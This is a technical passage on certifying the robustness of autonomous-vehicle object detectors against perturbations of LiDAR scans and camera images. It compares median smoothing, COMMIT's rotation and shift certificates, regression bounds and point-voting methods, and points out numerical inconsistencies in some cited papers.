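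Two cells can still have nearly equal scores when an object's centre lies between them. Here too, the verifier can certify a small group of cells instead of a single cell. This requires one cell in the group whose lowest possible score reaches the threshold and exceeds the highest possible score of every cell bordering the group. The highest-scoring cell in the group is then always a peak. If every cell in the group also gives an adequate box, the detector always reports an adequate box for the object, unless top-k selection removes it.

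This design also suits existing tools. Finding the highest score in a neighbourhood is a max-pooling operation, which α,β-CROWN supports along with sigmoid and trigonometric functions. Developers could add the peak test and box decoding to the network as extra layers, as the designers of other competition benchmarks have done with calculations that the specification format could not express. This advantage disappears if the detector then runs NMS on the peaks.

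Exact comparisons are sensitive to rounding, whichever design the developer chooses. Two nearly equal scores can change order when different hardware or software adds the same numbers in a different sequence. Ladner and colleagues faced a similar problem when checking claimed violations. They accepted results within 0.0001 of the limit as borderline, but did not use them to penalize a verifier that had reported a proof. A certificate for the software in a vehicle would need a similar margin in every comparison of scores or overlaps, wide enough to cover the software's rounding errors.

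## Certifying a whole detector by median smoothing

Median smoothing can certify limits on a detector's boxes without the step-by-step rules that bound propagation needs. Chiang and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for object detection in photographs. It runs the complete detector on many noisy copies of the input and calculates limits for each box from the spread of the results. The method works with any detector, but it takes thousands of runs per input, and the noise can blur the objects in a LiDAR scan.

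### Turning a detector into a regression

Chiang and colleagues chain three components. A denoiser removes some of the added noise, an ordinary detector (including its NMS step) finds the boxes, and an encoding step writes them into a fixed-length list. Each box in a photograph fills five entries in the list, four for its corner coordinates and one for its class. Each entry is the output of a regression, a function that turns an image into a single number, so certifying the detector means certifying many separate regressions.

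The proof does not depend on how these functions work internally, so the limits hold even if their outputs jump when a point crosses a pillar wall or NMS picks a different box.

### Why averaging fails

The obvious way to combine the noisy results is to average them, but the known guarantee for an average depends on the full range of possible outputs. If the outputs always lie between l and u and their mean is g, a perturbation of length e keeps the mean between

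l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − e/σ) and l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + e/σ),

where m = (g − l)/(u − l) and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

PointPillars has a detection range for cars of up to 70.4 m ahead. If the mean predicted distance is 35.2 m and e/σ is 1.44, the formula allows any mean from 5.3 to 65.1 m. These bounds would be the same even if every noisy run put the car at exactly 35.2 m, because the formula uses only the mean and not the spread. It gives no guarantee for an output with no fixed limits.

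Averages are also sensitive to outliers. If half the runs return one car and half return another, the average box lies between them, where there may be no car.

### The median bound

The median avoids both problems. Chiang and colleagues prove that, for any perturbation of length less than e, the median of the noisy outputs stays between two percentiles of the outputs for the unaltered input:

Φ(−e/σ) and Φ(e/σ).

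Their main experiment uses e = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so e/σ is 1.44. The limits are therefore the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

The proof turns the regression back into a yes-or-no question, whether the output is at most t, where t is the 92.5th percentile of the predicted distance. The answer is yes in 92.5% of noisy runs. By the result for smoothed classifiers, a perturbation of length e can lower this share to Φ(1.44 − 1.44), or 50%, at worst. At least half of the outputs are still at most t, so the median is too. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit.

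The limits are narrow when the noisy runs give similar predictions. If the predicted distances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the median can move by at most 14.4 cm.

The same proof works for percentiles other than the median. A developer who worries more about overestimating a car's distance than underestimating it could report the 25th percentile of the distance. With e/σ = 1.44, no allowed perturbation could push the reported distance above the 78th percentile, compared with the 92.5th for the median.

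### Limits from a finite number of runs

Chiang and colleagues estimate these percentiles from 2,000 noisy copies. They sort the 2,000 results for each place in the list and choose two as limits. On average, 1,850 results fall below the true 92.5th percentile, but the number varies by chance, so they take the upper limit from further up the sorted list. They use the binomial distribution of this number to calculate how far up to go. 99.999% confidence in each limit requires the 102nd and 1,899th results. In the example with a standard deviation of 10 cm, this widens the limit from 14.4 to about 16.4 cm.

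The formula printed in the paper appears to be off by one. Taken literally, it selects the 1,898th result, which gives slightly less than the stated confidence.

A scan with 50 boxes, each described by seven numbers and a class, needs 800 upper and lower limits, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 0.8%. At 10 scans a second, that could mean a scan with a false limit every 12 or 13 seconds. Higher confidence requires little adjustment, since allowing only one error in a billion for each limit moves the sample chosen as the upper limit by fewer than 20 places in the sorted list.

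The number of runs also limits how large a perturbation the method can certify. With 2,000 runs and 99.999% confidence, the limit is about 2.5σ, because beyond that even the largest result is not a safe upper bound.

Another gap is that the proof bounds the exact median, while the vehicle's software can only estimate it from its own noisy runs. Covering this second error at the same confidence would raise the upper percentile from 92.5 to about 94 with 2,000 runs, and to about 97.5 with 100.

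### Lining up the boxes

The bound is only useful if each place in the list refers to the same object in nearly every run. An extra box in some runs breaks this alignment. Suppose a LiDAR detector finds cars at 10, 20 and 30 m in every run, and a false box at 5 m in 30% of them. The table shows the distances when the encoding step sorts the boxes from nearest to farthest.

| Place | 70% of runs | 30% of runs | Median | Certified limits |
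|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 5 m | 10 m | 5 to 10 m |
| 2 | 20 m | 10 m | 20 m | 10 to 20 m |
| 3 | 30 m | 20 m | 30 m | 20 to 30 m |
| 4 | Empty | 30 m | Empty | 30 m to empty |

The detector found each car in every run and all three medians are correct, but the limits are too wide to certify any of the cars. The false box would not affect the limits if it appeared in at most 101 of 2,000 runs.

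Sorting the boxes in separate bins for each class and image region keeps an unstable detection of a dog in one corner from affecting the boxes for cars. Separating the classes also avoids taking a median of class labels as if they were numbers. If cars are class 1, pedestrians class 2 and cyclists class 3, and 40% of runs predict a car, 20% a pedestrian and 40% a cyclist, the median label is "pedestrian", the least common of the three.

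Smaller bins can make certification harder. Certifying that an object is present requires its place to be filled in at least 1,899 of the 2,000 runs. An object on the border between two bins may land in each of them half the time, in which case it can't be certified in either.

LiDAR boxes bring two more difficulties. Two cars in neighbouring lanes can be almost the same distance away, so a small change can reverse their order and mix up their sideways positions, which are several metres apart. Reported yaw also jumps from 180° to −180°, so sorting the runs by yaw puts nearly identical headings, such as 179° and −179°, at opposite ends of the list. Smoothing the sine and cosine of the yaw as separate outputs would avoid this.

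### Results on photographs

Chiang and colleagues tested three pretrained detectors on the 5,000 COCO test images. They counted a box as certified if its worst-case IoU with the labelled object was above 0.5. The table gives average precision for perturbations of length up to 0.36.

| Detector | Without smoothing | Smoothed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
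| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing alone reduced YOLOv3's average precision by about a third, and its certified average precision was less than a tenth of the original. By comparison, the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues smoothed reached a certified accuracy of 49% for a larger perturbation of 0.5, although accuracy and average precision are different measures.

The denoiser was essential because the detectors had not been trained on noisy images. Without it, the smoothed average precision of YOLOv3 fell from 32.04% to 9.49%, and its certified average precision fell from 4.18% to 0.44%.

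In a separate test on 500 images with a score threshold of 0.8, the smoothed YOLOv3 had a precision of 89.30% but a recall of only 16.07%, even before certification.

| Perturbation length | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified precision | 63.13% | 41.39% | 28.86% | 15.82% |
| Certified recall | 13.46% | 10.79% | 9.10% | 6.78% |

At 0.36, the method still certified more than half of the objects that the smoothed detector found. Precision fell much faster, because the number of boxes that perturbations might produce grows quickly with the perturbation length.

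The researchers also attacked the smoothed detector, which reduced its recall by only 1.1%, and concluded that the certificate probably understates the true robustness by a wide margin. That may be right, but the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each step's direction from five noisy samples, so a stronger attack might have reduced recall further.

These perturbations are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.36 spread equally over a 640 by 480 colour image changes each value by about a tenth of one 8-bit brightness step.

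### The noise budget of a LiDAR scan

The same mathematics applies to LiDAR, with perturbations measured in metres. A perturbation length of 0.36 m is a limit for the whole scan, calculated as the square root of the sum of every point's squared displacement. The table shows how far points can move within this limit and what would be needed to cover a 2 cm shift of each point, the stated accuracy of the nuScenes sensor. The last column gives the noise needed to keep e/σ at 1.44.

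| Points that move | Shift allowed by 0.36 m | Budget for 2 cm each | Noise needed for 2 cm each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 cm | 2 cm | 1.4 cm |
| 36 (rear of a car at 60 m) | 6 cm | 12 cm | 8 cm |
| 100 | 3.6 cm | 20 cm | 14 cm |
| 338 (rear of a car at 20 m) | 2 cm | 37 cm | 26 cm |
| 100,000 | 1.1 mm | 6.3 m | 4.4 m |

A budget of 0.36 m is therefore useful against an attacker who can move only the points on one car. It does not cover ordinary measurement error, which affects every point in the scan. Covering a 2 cm shift of 100,000 points would take noise with a standard deviation of 4.4 m, about the length of a car. Even at the 2.5σ cap for 2,000 runs, the standard deviation would have to be 2.5 m. No detector could find a pedestrian in a scan with that much noise.

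Noise of 0.25 m is already severe. It is larger than a 16 cm pillar, so it moves about 94% of the points into a different pillar. The flat rear of a car becomes a cloud about 1 m thick, and a pedestrian's outline largely disappears. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) rates noise of 0.2, presumably in metres, as heavy when it affects only 20% of the points, whereas smoothing applies noise of 0.25 m to all of them. A detector would need either a denoiser designed for point clouds or training on noisy scans, which Huang and colleagues used before smoothing their detector.

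A specification that allows errors only in the measured range would make the noise less harmful. Each point could move only along its laser beam, so the noise could be restricted to the beam too, and a denoiser could use the points' unchanged directions. But this would not reduce the budget, because 100,000 range errors of 2 cm still have an L2 norm of 6.3 m.

Running time is the other obstacle. PointPillars processes 62 scans a second, so it needs about 32 seconds to process 2,000 noisy copies of one scan. A vehicle that records 10 scans a second would need a detector over 300 times as fast to process that many copies of every scan in real time.

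### Tighter certificates for regression

Six years after median smoothing appeared, *LipSSD* still describes certified defences for object detectors as at an early stage. Its review of the field discusses no other smoothing method for detectors. Most later progress has been in regression in general.

*RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) defines robustness through the probability that an output is valid, and analyses smoothing by a plain average. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) discards the most extreme outputs before averaging. This α-smoothing comes close to taking the median when it discards nearly all of the outputs. The paper tests it on visual positioning, which estimates a camera's location from its images.

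Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, point out that both guarantees compare the smoothed output with the original model's output, although the smoothed model is the one in use. Their own certificate limits how far the smoothed mean can move from its value for the unaltered input. If the noisy outputs have variance C, the mean moves by less than t for every perturbation shorter than

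R = σ √ln(1 + t²/C).

They then add the gradient of the smoothed output, which measures how quickly it changes as the input changes. If G is the length of this gradient, the largest possible shift at radius R is

√(C − σ²G²) √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + RG.

For a model whose output is a linear function of its input, C equals σ²G², so the first term is zero and the bound equals the exact shift, RG.

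Zhang and Frank tested a version that also uses known limits on the output. Their test network predicts the rotation of handwritten digits. With a tolerance of 10°, the mean certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 90% setting is a statistical confidence for one method and a target probability of an acceptable output for the other. The confidence intervals are also only approximate for a finite number of samples. Separately, an attack broke the certificate for 2 of 100 images, which was within the failure rate the researchers expected.

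An improvement of 1.76 times would raise a LiDAR budget of 0.36 m to 0.63 m, a tenth of the budget needed to cover a 2 cm shift of every point. Detectors may not benefit that much, because the method relies on a mean, which is sensitive to outliers. If 1% of noisy runs miss a car and return another one 40 m away, the variance formula certifies a radius of only 0.13σ for a tolerance of 50 cm, and using the gradient can raise it to at most 0.42σ. Using known limits on the output might increase the radius further, but median smoothing can ignore an error that occurs in 1% of runs.

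### Noisy runs that disagree

Boxes are hard to line up because they fall into distinct groups. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) handles other outputs with this property by sorting the noisy outputs into clusters before smoothing them. One test predicts whether an oncoming driver will turn left or wait, where a compromise between the two predictions would describe neither action. Decisions based on the clustered predictions were risky in 2.5% of cases, compared with 7.5% for RS-Reg and 16.5% for α-smoothing. Clustering boxes by object might replace fixed bins, but a proof would have to cover perturbations that change the clusters.

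*TrajRS* (2026), which certifies predicted pedestrian paths, avoids the problem by taking a vote on whether the prediction error stays below a threshold. For a detector, the vote could be on whether the output contains a box with the right class and an IoU of at least 0.7 with the labelled car. The answer is yes or no, so the boxes don't have to be lined up, and the ordinary radius for smoothed classifiers applies. But the vote requires a label, which is available only in testing, and its result doesn't identify which box the vehicle should use.

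*Center Smoothing* (2021) compares whole outputs and picks the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. With 1 − IoU as the distance, this would work for a scene with one car. If more than half of the noisy boxes have an IoU of at least 0.9 with the car, any two of those boxes have an IoU of at least 0.8 with each other. The chosen box must therefore have an IoU of at least 0.8 with at least half of all the boxes. Because more than half of the boxes are close to the car, at least one box is in both groups, so the chosen box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the car. A full scene would still need a rule for deciding which boxes belong to the same object.

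### Less noise and fewer runs

A better denoiser would address the largest loss in the original experiments. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean each image before an ordinary classifier processes it. *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends the evaluation to other image tasks. A LiDAR version would need a diffusion model for point clouds that restores real pedestrians without adding false ones.

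Another option is to add the noise later in the network. *FS-IQA* (2025), which scores image quality, applies the median bound to a network's internal features. In a LiDAR detector, noise added after the point encoder would leave every point in its pillar. The certificate would then cover changes to the features, so a developer would still have to prove how much moving the points can change them, which brings back the problem of points near pillar walls.

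Sampling remains slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls slow prediction and certification the main weakness of smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying classifiers almost ten times as fast by approximating the network as linear around each input. That approximation would be doubtful for a pillar-based detector, because noise of 25 cm moves most points into a different pillar. Even with the same speedup, PointPillars would need about three seconds per scan.

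## Certified detection of a rotated or shifted vehicle

Median smoothing can cover much larger movements when a few numbers describe them. Turning a car by 30° moves many of its points by more than a metre, but a single angle determines all their new positions. Huang and colleagues use this in *COMMIT* to certify detectors that find a vehicle in camera images, LiDAR scans or both. Theirs seems to be the only published certificate for the 3D boxes predicted by detectors that use LiDAR.

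### The two movements

The certificate concerns the vehicle directly ahead. An attacker may either rotate that vehicle about its vertical axis by any angle up to 30° in either direction, or place it at any distance between 10 and 15 m. The camera image and the LiDAR scan change together, and the rest of the scene stays the same.

Huang and colleagues chose 30° because a car changing lanes usually turns by less. They started at 10 m because every detector they tested reliably found closer vehicles, and stopped at 15 m because performance dropped sharply there. Since 15 m is a short distance for LiDAR detection, the drop may reflect the small training set. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 15 m in about one second.

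The detection certificate guarantees that the smoothed score of the highest-scoring vehicle box stays at or above a threshold, usually 0.8. A separate box certificate guarantees that the smoothed box's IoU with the true box stays at or above a limit, usually 0.5.

### Dividing the movement into small steps

Huang and colleagues divide the rotation into 600 steps of 0.1° and the range of distances into 500 steps of 1 cm. For each step, they add noise to 1,000 copies of the image and scan at the step's starting point, and run the detector on every copy. The worst result across all steps decides whether the scene is certified.

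The samples cover only the grid points, so the method has to allow for the angles or distances between them. Let Mₓ be the largest distance between any image in a step and the image at its start, and let Mₚ be the same distance for the scan. If σₓ and σₚ are the noise levels for the camera and the LiDAR, the smoothed output anywhere in the step lies between the percentiles Φ(−d) and Φ(d) of the noisy outputs at the start, where

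d = √(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).

This is the usual percentile bound for median smoothing, with d in place of e/σ.

Suppose the car is 10 m away and its rear returns 1,360 points. Turning the car by 0.1° moves each point by about 4 mm, so Mₚ is about 15 cm. With σₚ = 0.25 m, the LiDAR part of d is 0.59. If the image change has length 0.1 and σₓ is also 0.25, the camera part is 0.4 and d is 0.71. The limits are then the 24th and 76th percentiles. A single step of 30° would make the LiDAR part about 175, but 1,000 samples are only enough for a d of up to about 2.35.

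The method uses separate noise levels for images and points because images are measured in pixel values and points in metres. The proof rescales the points so that both inputs have the same noise level, then applies the ordinary smoothing result. But the experiments set both levels to the same number (0.25 in the rotation tests and 0.5 in the shift tests), so they do not show whether separate levels help.

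Huang and colleagues intend this certificate for checks before deployment. A vehicle on the road could not compute it, because it has no images of the car ahead at hundreds of other angles. Certifying one scene against rotation takes 600,000 detector runs, or about 2.7 hours at the speed of PointPillars.

### The fine partition assumption

Nobody can measure Mₓ and Mₚ at every angle in a step, so Huang and colleagues assume that, within a small enough step, no two images or scans differ by more than those at its two ends. This fine partition assumption lets them replace each maximum with the distance between the images or scans at neighbouring grid points.

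They described the assumption as hard to prove and tested it on images from six places in a simulated town. They picked random pairs of angles within intervals of 0.06° and random pairs of distances within intervals of 7 cm. The images at the ends of each interval always differed at least as much as the images from the random pairs. But the angle intervals were narrower than the 0.1° steps in the certificate, and neither test included LiDAR scans.

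If the assumption fails in some step, the true d is larger than the calculated one. The guarantee still holds at the grid angles, but the detector could miss the vehicle at an angle between them.

The assumption holds for points fixed to a turning car, because they move further as the angle grows. But a real sensor's beams keep their directions, so they hit different points as the car turns, and a beam near the car's edge can switch between the car and a wall several metres behind it. If a beam passes through a small gap only in the middle of a step, the scan there differs greatly from the scans at both ends.

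Even where the assumption holds, these jumps should prevent certification. With σₚ = 0.25 m and 1,000 samples, Mₚ can be at most about 59 cm, so a single beam that jumps by a metre exceeds the limit for a step. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide appears 3.8 m wide from behind after turning by 30°, so dozens of columns of beams must switch from the background to the car during the turn. The number of points can also change, although the theorem assumes it is fixed.

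Huang and colleagues still certified every scene for some detectors, but do not explain how they matched the points in two scans. Their distances probably leave out the jumps. If so, the certificates apply to a simplified movement, not to the scans a real LiDAR sensor would record.

### Scenes and detectors

Huang and colleagues ran their experiments in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained the detectors on 3,500 frames from one simulated town, with Gaussian noise added, and used 15 places in the same town for certification. They varied the colour of the car ahead and added or removed buildings and pedestrians, which gave 62 scenes for each movement. The camera images were only 64 by 87 pixels.

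The preprint covers four detectors. SECOND uses only LiDAR, and MonoCon uses only a camera. CLOCs combines SECOND's candidate boxes with those of a camera detector, and FocalsConv adds camera data to a voxel-based LiDAR detector. On the simulated data, all four reached an average precision of 100%. On KITTI, their scores for cars range from 19% for MonoCon to 85% for FocalsConv, so the simulated scenes are much easier.

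The tables show the share of the 62 scenes in which the smoothed detector passed at every position tested in an attack, and the share with a certificate. "Score" means a detection score of at least 0.8, and "box" means an IoU of at least 0.5. The stated confidence is 95%.

| Detector | Turn up to | Score, attacked | Score, certified | Box, attacked | Box, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 10° | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
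| SECOND | 20° | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SECOND | 30° | 0% | 0% | 54.84% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 10° | 88.71% | 88.71% | 100% | 100% |
| CLOCs | 20° | 50.00% | 50.00% | 98.39% | 69.35% |
| CLOCs | 30° | 50.00% | 50.00% | 98.39% | 53.23% |
| FocalsConv | 10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| FocalsConv | 20° | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FocalsConv | 30° | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MonoCon | 10° | 80.65% | 75.81% | 82.26% | 0% |
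| MonoCon | 20° | 80.65% | 75.81% | 74.19% | 0% |
| MonoCon | 30° | 80.65% | 75.81% | 3.23% | 0% |

| Detector | Distance | Score, attacked | Score, certified | Box, attacked | Box, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 10–11 m | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SECOND | 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 80.65% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 10–11 m | 93.55% | 67.74% | 100% | 79.03% |
| CLOCs | 10–15 m | 83.87% | 61.29% | 80.65% | 48.39% |
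| FocalsConv | 10–11 m | 96.77% | 54.84% | 100% | 0% |
| FocalsConv | 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 8.06% | 0% |
| MonoCon | 10–11 m | 66.13% | 64.52% | 77.42% | 41.94% |
| MonoCon | 10–15 m | 27.42% | 27.42% | 1.61% | 0% |

The results only partly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that combining sensors improves robustness. CLOCs had the most certified boxes against shifts and against turns of 25° or more. But for turns of 15° or more, MonoCon had more certified scores than CLOCs, and FocalsConv had no certified boxes.

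### Why the two certificates disagree

The detection certificate bounds only the score, while the box certificate bounds only the seven box parameters. A detector can place a box accurately but give it a low score, as SECOND did. When Huang and colleagues lowered the score threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, they certified SECOND's detections in every scene for turns of up to 25°. Results at a common threshold of 0.8 therefore depend partly on how high each detector's scores usually are, as well as on whether it finds the car.

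FocalsConv, by contrast, kept a high score in every scene while its boxes became inaccurate. A motion planner would receive a detection of the vehicle ahead, but with a poor estimate of its position, size or heading.

The paper's introduction reports certified detection in all scenes and a certified IoU in 53.23% of them, but the first figure is for FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs. For rotations of up to 30°, CLOCs had a certified score in 31 of the 62 scenes and a certified box in 33. It had both in at least 2 scenes and at most 31, depending on how the two sets overlap.

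### Real failures and loose bounds

Comparing the attack results with the certificates shows which zeros come from the detector itself. The attack tried 6,000 angles spaced 0.01° apart, or 5,000 distances spaced 1 mm apart. A single number describes each movement, so this is close to an exhaustive search. A failure under attack is therefore a real failure of the smoothed detector, and a large gap between the two columns mostly comes from a loose bound.

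The detection bound is tight for CLOCs and turns of up to 30°, since half the scenes passed the attack and the same share had a certificate. Smoothing caused some failures for turns of up to 20°, where CLOCs kept a score of 0.8 in every scene without smoothing but in only half the scenes with it. For turns of up to 30°, smoothing raised the share of scenes that kept this score from 3.23% to 50%.

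The box certificates are much looser. FocalsConv withstood the attack in every scene for turns of up to 10°, but none of its boxes were certified. For turns of 15° or more, its boxes also failed under attack, so a tighter bound could not have certified them.

A finer grid would probably not help much. Huang and colleagues tested one on 15 scenes, dividing every range of angles into 600 steps. For turns of up to 10°, this reduces each step from 0.1° to 0.033° and should reduce Mₓ and Mₚ to about a third, yet the certified shares did not change. For turns of up to 20°, only FocalsConv's certified share at an IoU limit of 0.3 changed, rising from 0% to 13.33%.

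The bound on IoU is a more likely cause, because it is very loose when the heading is uncertain. The certified share fell to zero for every detector at an IoU threshold of about 0.6, so none of these boxes would be certified at the usual KITTI threshold of 0.7. Smoothed CLOCs still reached an IoU of 0.8 in 98.39% of scenes when the attack was limited to turns of 10°, so a tighter bound could certify many more boxes.

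### More noise

Doubling the noise halves d, which narrows the range between the percentiles, but it also makes detection harder. Huang and colleagues repeated the rotation test with a noise level of 0.5. For CLOCs, certified detection at 30° rose from 50.00% to 79.03%, and certified boxes at 25° rose from 67.74% to 91.93%. Most certified results for the two single-sensor detectors got worse. MonoCon's certified detection at 30° fell from 75.81% to 30.65%, and SECOND lost all its certified boxes.

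The reported box results for CLOCs at 30° cannot be right. At an IoU limit of 0.3, the certified share is 95.16% for turns of up to 25° but 98.39% for turns of up to 30°. The wider range includes the narrower one, so its share cannot be higher. The certified figures at 30° are identical to those for the lower noise level, which suggests a copying error.

### Reliability of the figures

The most striking result for SECOND is doubtful. The main table gives SECOND a certified IoU of 0.5 in all 62 scenes for rotations of up to 20°. In the finer-grid test, which used 15 of those scenes, none was certified even at an IoU limit of 0.3. The two results cannot both be correct for the same noise level and grid.

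Huang and colleagues' conference version, published in April 2025, keeps the main results for these four detectors and adds a fifth, MVX-Net, which also combines a camera and LiDAR. MVX-Net had the best certified detection against shifts, 85.48% for distances of 10 to 15 m, but no certified boxes. For turns of up to 30°, Huang and colleagues report a certified detection rate of 99.71%, although only 93.55% of scenes passed the attack. A certified share cannot exceed the share that survives an attack within the same range. The 99.71% also cannot be a share of 62 scenes, because 61 scenes would be 98.39% and all 62 would be 100%.

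The stated 95% confidence also needs a correction for boxes. The pseudocode divides the 5% error allowance among the steps, but each step uses 14 limits, an upper and a lower one for each of the seven box parameters. The chance that at least one limit is wrong could therefore be as high as 70%. Dividing the allowance by 14 as well would fix this and loosen the limits only slightly. In the earlier example, each limit would move by about eight places in the sorted list of 1,000 results.

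More seriously, the pseudocode appears to confuse an error probability with a confidence level. In the same example, the lower limit should be about the 190th result from the bottom. The pseudocode as written chooses about the 290th, which is above the 24th percentile and makes the guarantee too strong. The printed procedure is therefore unsound, though the experiments may have used correct code.

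### Several vehicles

Huang and colleagues say that extending COMMIT to several objects would be straightforward, because they could line up the boxes as Chiang and colleagues did for photographs. The grid does not grow if only one vehicle moves. But lining up the boxes is itself difficult, and COMMIT avoids this by using only the highest-scoring vehicle box.

Extending the method to vehicles that turn independently is mathematically straightforward but impractical for a busy street, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Two vehicles with 600 steps each have 360,000 combinations, which would need 360 million detector runs. At the speed of PointPillars, certifying one scene would take about 67 days for two vehicles and about 110 years for three. The bound on d also grows, because the method adds up the changes caused by each vehicle's step.

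No later work seems to have extended COMMIT to full scenes. *MMCert* (2024) claims to provide the first certified defence for multi-modal models, which combine different kinds of input, and lists object detection as one use of such models. Recent studies of LiDAR detectors still measure robustness with attacks. In July 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues called for benchmarks that test whether design changes improve robustness as well as accuracy.

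## Guarantees against added and removed points in a scene

COMMIT's proof assumes that a scan keeps the same number of points. False echoes can add points, and lost echoes can remove them. Voting methods cover both cases because their guarantees limit how many points can change rather than how far each one can move. But voting requires many separate views of the same object, and distant objects return too few points to provide them.

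### How a vote counts points

PointGuard, the method of Liu and colleagues, classifies thousands of random subsets of an object's points and takes the most common label. If each subset contains 16 of the object's 2,048 points and 30 points are modified, about 21% of the subsets contain at least one modified point. In the worst case, all of these subsets switch from the correct label to the second most common one, so the correct label must start with a lead of more than 42 percentage points to remain the most common.

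PointCert, by Zhang and colleagues, divides the points into separate groups. It writes out each point's coordinates as text and applies a hash function, which turns the text into a number that determines the point's group. Each point belongs to one group, so adding or deleting a point affects only one group's vote. Modifying a point can affect two votes, because the point may move to another group. With 400 groups, 50 modified points can change at most 100 votes. The guarantee is deterministic because this count involves no sampling.

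### A distant car in 20 groups

The obvious extension to a scene is to divide the points of the whole scan into groups, run a detector on each group and combine the boxes. With 20 groups, each group has about 6,000 of the 120,000 points in an average KITTI scan.

Suppose a car returns 60 points, which is typical for the rear of a car about 48 m from the Velodyne HDL-64E. Each of the 20 groups then gets three of them on average. Because hashing is effectively random, about 18 groups get five or fewer, and one probably gets none. With so few points, a detector that finds the car easily in the full scan would miss it in most groups, and the vote would fail even without an attack.

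Using fewer groups puts more points in each but leaves fewer votes. If the detector needs about 10 points to find a car, this car has enough for only six groups. Even if the detector finds the car in all six, a majority vote can tolerate only two added or deleted points. At 20 m, the rear of the same car returns about 340 points, enough for 34 groups and a tolerance of 16 changed points. The number of changed points a vote can tolerate therefore falls with the square of the distance, as the number of returns does.

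Training can help to some extent, and Zhang and colleagues got their best results by training the classifier on the small groups of points it would have to label. They also tried a completion network, which fills in missing points before classification. Given three points on a distant car, such a network would have to infer whether there was a car at all. Chandorkar and colleagues found that ordinary detectors were already fragile on the sparse 32-beam scans in nuScenes when an attack deleted points.

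Hashing the coordinates also makes the method unsuitable for measurement noise. A millimetre error changes the text being hashed and can move the point to another group, so the certificate has to count every slightly displaced point as modified. A LiDAR version could group points by the row and column of the beam that recorded them. Changing a point's range would then affect one group instead of two, and each group would resemble an evenly thinned scan, but noise across the whole scan would still affect every group.

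### The limit on deleted points

If an attacker may delete r points from a scan and an object produced r or fewer, the attacker can delete every point on the object. The scan then contains no measurement of the object, so no certificate that relies on LiDAR alone can guarantee its detection, whichever detector is used.

The object still leaves a gap where it blocked the view of the road or a wall behind it. But absorbing and transparent surfaces can leave the same gap, so a detector that reported a car in every gap would also report cars that do not exist. A motion planner can still treat the gap as unknown space and slow down, which does not require detecting the object.

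This limit sets a maximum distance at which an object can be certified. With the beam spacing of the HDL-64E, the rear of a car returns about 100 points at 37 m, and a pedestrian 60 cm wide and 1.7 m tall returns about 100 at 24 m. A certificate against 100 deleted points cannot cover either object at a greater distance.

Voting methods can guarantee detection against far fewer deletions than this limit. The car with 60 returns could in principle stay detectable after 59 deletions, but with 10 points per group, no vote could guarantee its detection against more than five.

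### What the groups can vote on

Voting on boxes has the same matching problem as median smoothing. One solution is to cluster similar boxes from different groups and keep the clusters that enough groups support. This preserves the boxes, but the proof has to cover changes to the clusters. For example, an attacker who controls one group can merge the clusters for two parked cars by placing a long box across both.

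Voting on fixed ground cells avoids this problem. The detector runs on each group separately, and a group votes for a cell if any box detected in that group overlaps the cell. The combined system marks a cell as occupied if at least h groups vote for it.

The guarantee follows from PointCert's counting argument. Let V be the number of votes for a cell in the unaltered scan, and let a be the number of groups that one changed point can affect: 1 for an added or deleted point and 2 for a modified one. After t changes, at most a·t groups contain different points. Every other group gives the same boxes as before, so the new number of votes lies between

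V − a·t and V + a·t.

An occupied cell therefore stays marked if

t ≤ (V − h)/a,

and an empty cell stays unmarked if

t ≤ (h − 1 − V)/a.

The proof treats the detector as a black box, so it needs no bounds for voxels or non-maximum suppression. But the detector must return the same boxes for the same points, so developers would have to remove any randomness, such as in which points PointPillars drops from a full pillar.

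The table gives the number of added or deleted points that three example cells could tolerate with 20 groups. For modified points, the numbers are half as large, rounded down.

| Votes needed (h) | Nearby car, 18 votes | Distant car, 6 votes | Empty cell, 1 false vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | Not detected | 8 |

Lowering the threshold protects real objects better but makes false ones harder to prevent. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single changed point can alter all the boxes from its group, so the changed points can be anywhere in the scan. The guarantee also covers all certified cells at once, because the changed points affect the same few groups in every cell.

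The groups can vote on each class separately or only on whether the cell is occupied. The second version is easier to certify, because a group in which a thinned-out car is misclassified as a cyclist still votes that the cell is occupied. Neither version certifies an exact box, and two cars in neighbouring cells may look like one long object. But if the cells along the near edge of a car are certified, the planner can locate that edge to within about the width of a cell.

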